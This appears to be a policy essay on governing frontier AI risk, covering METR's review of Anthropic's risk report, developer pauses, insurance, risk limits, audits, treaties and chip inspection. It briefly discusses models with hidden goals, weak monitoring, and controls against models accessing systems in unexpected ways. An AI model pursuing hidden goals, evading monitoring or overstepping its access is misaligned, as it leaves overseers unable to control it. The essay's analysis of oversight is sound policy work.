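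METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, checked this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

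The reason for judging a model's risk to be low determines how long that judgement will hold. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals, and a 0.1% chance that a model with such goals could carry out a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 in 10,000. If a more capable successor had a 10% chance of succeeding and the chance of hidden goals stayed the same, the total would be 1 in 100. An argument based on the first model's weakness therefore no longer holds once models become more capable, whereas one based on good alignment might still apply to the successor.

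METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that Anthropic's methods would produce a reassuring report 95% of the time if the risk were low and 70% of the time if it were high. The report should then lower the reader's estimate only to about 16%. If the methods would produce a reassuring report only 10% of the time when the risk was high, the estimate should fall to about 3%. Even a long and careful report can be weak evidence of low risk if it would probably have reached the same conclusion had the risk been high.

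METR's review had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change. Examples that appeared only in the internal version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

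METR had much better access for its next assessment, which covered the use of AI to speed up AI research. In its review of the report's "Risks from automated R&D" section (METR, 2026), it again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

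The stated reason for this secrecy is plausible, since a method that speeds up research would also help Anthropic's competitors. But outsiders can't check whether Anthropic also removed anything embarrassing. METR could at least publish its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), based this on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a document saying that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true.

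The policy that Anthropic abandoned in February would have required it to pause before its models reached such a threshold if it lacked adequate safeguards. The main automatic consequence under the current policy is an outside review if a report on a highly capable model leaves out important evidence. Anthropic would have to delay only if it had a clear lead or if every close rival could show that its own models were safe.

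METR and Anthropic looked at much the same evidence and agreed that the risk was low, so METR's findings don't support the accusation that Anthropic was wildly optimistic about the models it had. Optimism better explains Anthropic's confidence in its safeguards, which METR did not share. Or the two groups may have been answering different questions. Anthropic had to decide whether to keep using its current models, and for that decision it doesn't matter much whether they are harmless because they are well aligned or because they are weak.

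### Does taking part make AI safer?

Developers say they accept these risks because the world would be more dangerous without their involvement. In his November essay, Amodei argues that Anthropic reduces the risk from the whole industry through a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety practices. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they rejected which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says that once a few people have done this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

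If this works, it could justify building a dangerous technology, because a small improvement at every rival may outweigh the danger that one more developer adds. Suppose the other companies together have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic's own models have a separate 2% chance. Building those models then reduces the total risk only if Anthropic's example lowers its rivals' risk by at least 12%, from 15% to about 13.3%. If Anthropic's presence also speeds its rivals up, its example has to offset that added risk too.

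There is some evidence for this kind of influence. GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and nobody can observe what the industry would have done without Anthropic. Rivals can also influence Anthropic, which gave up its promise to pause because of what they might do.

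Both Anthropic and OpenAI have said that companies can't solve the problem alone. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories to stop and check on each other. The same week, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). We would expect such statements from companies that feel trapped in a race, but they are also easy to make while no common limit exists. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

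Anthropic did slow down five months later. On 30 November Amodei disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In August, when OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic had argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary.

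Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on news of the delay. This is a reason to doubt that shareholders always force companies to hurry, though one day's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have concluded that a model worth holding back must be very powerful. Nolan also notes that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies, so it needed to repair its reputation as well as reduce the danger.

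These delays show that a leading developer can stop for a while without a treaty or a law, but not that it would accept falling behind, which a long pause might require. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise would mean more if he said beforehand what evidence would change his mind, and who besides Anthropic would judge whether that evidence had appeared.

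## Rules that make collective decision-makers answer for risk

Amodei promised to stop if Anthropic lost confidence in safety, but Anthropic itself would decide whether that had happened. In other dangerous industries, insurers, regulators and courts make part of that judgement. Their rules address different causes of risk-taking, so a rule that addresses one cause may not affect the others. For example, making a company pay for harm to strangers does little about overconfidence.

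### Liability with compulsory insurance

Liability gives a company a financial reason to avoid harming people outside it, but that reason is weaker for harm the company couldn't afford to pay for (the judgment-proof problem). Compulsory insurance extends the incentive to such harm, because an insurer that may have to pay will want to inspect the company and charge more for dangerous practices.

Petrol stations provide some evidence that requiring owners to buy private insurance reduces risk. In the 1990s Michigan closed a public fund that had paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks. Station owners then had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. In 2011, Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that leaks in Michigan had fallen by more than 20% relative to states that kept a public fund.

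Insurance can also make people careless. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that compulsory car insurance in American states led to more road deaths, apparently because insured drivers had less to lose. An insurer can inspect a tank more easily than a driver's habits, which may explain the difference. AI insurance would probably help only if insurers could see how a developer trains and monitors its models.

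Nuclear power is the usual precedent for insuring AI. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear site must have private insurance, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The operator owes nothing above that total, and Congress decides whether the victims get more.

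The shared contributions give operators a reason to watch each other, since a company with ten reactors could owe almost $1.6 billion for another operator's accident. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the industry created its own inspectorate, and its mutual insurer considers the inspectors' ratings when setting premiums. AI developers could copy this arrangement, but if six of them promised $20 billion each, the $120 billion would cover less than a quarter of a $500 billion disaster.

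The cap amounts to a subsidy, because operators don't pay to insure the largest possible losses. Estimates of its value range from about $600,000 to $22 million per reactor per year. They differ widely because accidents of that size are too rare to provide much data, and AI insurers would have even less.

Removing the cap doesn't solve the problem either. Japan puts no limit on what a nuclear operator owes, but it required the owner of the Fukushima plant to arrange only ¥120 billion of cover. Compensation for the 2011 disaster has exceeded ¥10 trillion, and the government had to rescue the company.

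The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts charge AI developers for uninsurable risks when a smaller accident reveals them. Suppose a careless practice has a 5% chance of causing an accident that the company can pay for, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $500 million. If the smaller accident happened, the court would add $500 million ÷ 0.05 = $10 billion in punitive damages, so the company would face the full expected cost of both. But a court would have to estimate both probabilities, which would be difficult. The method also fails if the catastrophe happens without a smaller accident first, or if the smaller accident is so unlikely that the damages would be more than the company could pay.

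### Numerical risk limits

Directors can all agree that a risk is "acceptable" while imagining very different risks. A numerical limit prevents this, and several industries have one.

| Industry | Event | Limit or benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airliners in the US and Europe | One kind of catastrophic system failure | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| US nuclear power | Serious damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
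| British industrial sites | Death of a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per year |

Regulators derived the aviation figure from past accident rates. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, so they allowed each one to occur once per billion flight hours.

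Confirming such a low figure by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts they understand. If two independent sensors each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion.

The calculation is unreliable if its assumptions are wrong. Boeing rated a malfunction of new flight-control software on its 737 MAX as less than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to respond within seconds. The strictest requirements therefore didn't apply, and Boeing let the software act on a single sensor. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

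Nuclear power's record is also worse than its benchmark. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had wrecked five cores, or one per 2,900 reactor-years. The benchmark was American and didn't bind the Soviet Union or Japan. Still, three of the five cores melted after a single tsunami, which shows that a calculation that treats failures as independent can underestimate the risk when they share a cause.

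AI developers can't yet break a model down into parts with known failure rates. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that companies should therefore use risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds, the levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards, and rely on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence before building one. He called this probability the "Compton constant", though nobody has found a calculation behind Compton's own figure.

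A limit on each person's risk isn't enough when everyone could die together. The British limit, applied to everyone alive, would permit a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction every year. Under a Dutch guideline for hazardous sites, the permitted yearly chance of an accident falls with the square of the number killed. It should be below 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people and below 1 in 10 million for one that kills a hundred. Extended to eight billion deaths, the formula gives a yearly limit of about 1 in 6 × 10²², which no developer could show it had met.

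Even so, a much looser limit could change decisions if the developer had to prove that its model met the limit. Suppose the limit were 1%, and experts' estimates of a new model's risk ranged from 0.01% to 10%. The developer could release the model if the regulator had to prove that it was too dangerous, but would have to wait for better evidence if the developer had to prove that it was safe enough.

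### Making executives personally responsible

When many people contribute to a decision, each can feel that someone else is responsible for it. HBOS, a large British bank, needed a rescue in the 2008 crisis, yet by 2013 regulators had penalised only one of its executives. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which since 2016 has required each bank to record which senior manager is responsible for each part of its business. Regulators can fine or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area, and banks can reclaim bonuses up to ten years later. A manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years, though prosecutors brought no such case in the regime's first nine years.

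In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved people's behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator. The rules also applied to all the banks at once, so there was no similar group to compare them with. The New England bank presidents who risked their family's money are better evidence that personal exposure makes bankers careful, but they stood to lose much more than a typical fine.

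The regime has had some effect on individuals. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that wasn't ready, and many couldn't get into their accounts. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million and its chief information officer £81,620. They found that he had accepted a supplier's assurance of readiness without checking it properly.

A similar law for AI could require developers to name one person responsible for each training run, release and emergency shutdown. That might have shortened the confusion at OpenAI in September. But fines would not deter a founder who stood to gain $60 million from a launch with a 1% chance of disaster, because a fine imposed only after a disaster would have to exceed $6 billion to outweigh the gain. It would be more practical to penalise misconduct before any disaster, for example by making executives forfeit shares if they withheld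 test results from the board.

### Judging the outcome or the decision

The TSB penalty was for a bad process as well as a bad result. Executives who are held accountable only for results can benefit from taking dangerous risks. Someone who runs a 1% risk of disaster every year has a 95% chance of leaving after five years with a clean record. An executive who is already failing may even prefer a gamble that will probably fail, like leaders who fight on in losing wars.

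Judging people by results can also encourage them to hide bad news. Suppose an engineer finds a flaw that has a 2% chance of causing an accident. Reporting it would delay a launch and do 5 units of damage to the engineer's career. Concealing it would do 100 units of damage if the accident happened, or 2 on average, so a selfish engineer stays quiet. If auditors have a 10% chance of discovering the concealment and the penalty is 50 units, the average damage from concealment rises to 7 units, and the engineer is better off reporting the flaw.

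In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that having to justify a decision improves people's thinking only under certain conditions. People need to know in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning. The audience should be well informed and care about accuracy, and people should not be able to guess its views. If people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. If they have already committed themselves, they look for ways to defend what they did.

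In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, students invested in a product that then did badly. They put less additional money into it if they expected others to judge how they decided. This is relevant to an AI developer that has already spent billions of dollars on a model, though the students weren't risking their own careers.

Judging results works better when people get frequent feedback. Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Those who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning. A developer can similarly judge its monitoring team by how quickly it handles real alarms. But a catastrophe may happen once or never, so decisions about it have to be judged almost entirely on how well they were made.

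A company can meet a process requirement by writing a long justification for a decision it has already made. An outside reviewer should therefore see the evidence before the company decides, and the company shouldn't know which conclusion the reviewer favours.

### Protecting staff who report dangers

Employees often see a danger before auditors do. In 2010, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees had exposed 17% of them. The share was 41% in healthcare, where the law can give a whistleblower part of any money the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said their employer had fired them, forced them out or changed their duties significantly.

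Protection against retaliation works only if executives expect someone to enforce it. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a colleague he had hired. Regulators fined him £642,430 but let him keep his job.

Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly cover illegal conduct, and building a dangerous AI model may be legal. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. A California law in force since January 2026 protects staff who handle safety incidents if they report a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report dangers internally. Engineers who aren't responsible for safety may see the same evidence, but the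 law's special protection doesn't cover all of them.

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own errors confidentially to NASA and usually avoid a penalty if the error was unintentional and they report it within ten days. This approach suits near misses, because punishing people for them would mainly discourage reporting, but it would be a poor way to deal with an executive who knowingly concealed a danger.

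### The White House Accord and outside auditors

Auditors could correct an overconfident company as well as a dishonest one. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which requires outside audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each board evaluate the auditors' reports.

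The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some with the administration in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum standards for those controls, and try to have an independent board committee check its compliance |

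The controls are aimed at incidents like the one in the summer. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways".

The commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments also don't require a company to delay a model if an auditor finds a serious problem.

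Who chooses and pays auditors can affect what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Under the accord, AI companies hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment.

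Outside evaluators need access as much as independence, and they also need the freedom to publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They are to verify safety practices and report incidents. They are also to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company uses its computing power.

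Amodei wants a law to require such access everywhere. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists auditing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself among the principles he proposes for legislation. Unlike a company's own promise, a law would prevent a developer with strict auditors from losing customers to one without any.

### The Paris Call and proposed treaties

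A law in one country doesn't bind developers elsewhere. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories included France, Britain, Canada and Japan, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The developers promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. They promised to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The signatories committed to sharing information about serious incidents, but agreed only to explore whether a formal mechanism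 for cooperation would help.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement lacks enforcement power. The criticism is fair, since the agreement has no penalties. But prompt incident warnings could still be useful, because a developer that learns how a rival's safeguards failed can check its own. Warnings might also build some of the trust that makes mutual care possible when the danger is high enough.

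Other proposals are much stricter. Bostrom describes a call by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for an indefinite global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted a treaty that would forbid using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen such chips would need about five years to reach the training limit.

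Inspectors could enforce a limit like this by checking chips. Under a scheme that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare a sample of these records with what the developer had declared. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and uses 10,000 of them for a secret training run. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. If the secret run uses only 1,000 chips, their chance is 26%. Inspectors would miss a secret run on unregistered chips, so a treaty would also have to track chips from the factory.

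Arms control shows how much inspection matters. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under a 1987 treaty that let each side inspect the other's sites. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining.

Better algorithms could make a limit on computing power obsolete. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that now needs 10²⁴ operations would need less than a hundredth as many in five years. This is a reason to restrict research on algorithms too, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can track researchers' ideas.

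### Limits on capability

OpenAI has proposed limiting what models can do instead of the computing power used to train them. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

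They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the next three words of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean of those probabilities is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

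In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures. He agrees that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be. But he argues that it misses much of what makes models capable, because it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to write code and solve problems without affecting the measured loss. A company at the limit could therefore keep making its model more capable through more reinforcement learning, and Kaplan thinks the limit would push companies to do so.

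He also thinks the measure is easy to game. For example, a developer could leave out training text that resembles the test, so the model would score worse on it while improving at other tasks. A limit would have to combine loss with direct tests of dangerous abilities, and outsiders would have to choose some of the tests.

The larger gap is enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that cheated. Altman and Brockman argue that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules, and say OpenAI's September pause had "a real competitive cost". By the same reasoning, a company could gain by secretly exceeding the limit while its rivals kept to it.

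### When strict limits do harm

Rules can also cause deaths. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its other reactors and replaced their output with imported fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people used less heating in cold weather as a result, and that this caused more deaths than the accident. As with deaths caused by slow drug approval, few of these would have attracted any blame.

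Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or, if the pause exempted national security, to the armed forces. Suppose AI development carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a pause lets careful developers cut this to 5%. If a third of the work moved to places where the risk was 20%, the average risk would return to 10%, and if more moved, it would rise above that.

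A pause could also end with a dangerous jump in capability. If better chips and algorithms quadrupled developers' effective computing power each year, developers would have 64 times as much after a three-year pause. People would have had no chance to get used to the models in between. Raising the limit in steps, as Altman and Brockman suggest, would reduce this danger, but someone would have to enforce every step.

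If a pause comes too early, people may think it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Poorly written rules could also produce "safety theater", in which paperwork crowds out real safety work. These are good reasons to tie a pause to evidence about what models can do, and to judge a rule by what it stops.

Some of Bostrom's other dangers are harder to avoid together. He worries that a temporary pause could become permanent, and an expiry date would guard against that. But if the pause expired before the safety problems were solved, developers could wait for it to end. He also worries that a pause would need enforcement strong enough to push society towards totalitarianism, but weak enforcement would let secret projects continue. Inspecting chips is much less intrusive than watching researchers, so a treaty limited to chips may be the better compromise, even if it has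 to become stricter as algorithms improve.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these harms are, so the list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Any public warning about AI could cause several of them, such as extremism or a loss of credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen. He also acknowledges possible benefits, such as more money for safety research even if the campaign for a pause fails.

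Opponents of strict rules often argue that a careful country will fall behind. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, replies that countries compete on the benefits left after subtracting losses from accidents. Suppose one country adopts advanced AI immediately and gains 100 a year but loses 40 to accidents. Another starts two years later with better precautions, gains 100 a year and loses only 20. The second country catches up eight years after the first one started, then pulls ahead. This is a good argument about frequent, survivable accidents, which are Jackson's main concern. It gives a country no reason to wait if it believes that the first superintelligence will decide the whole contest.
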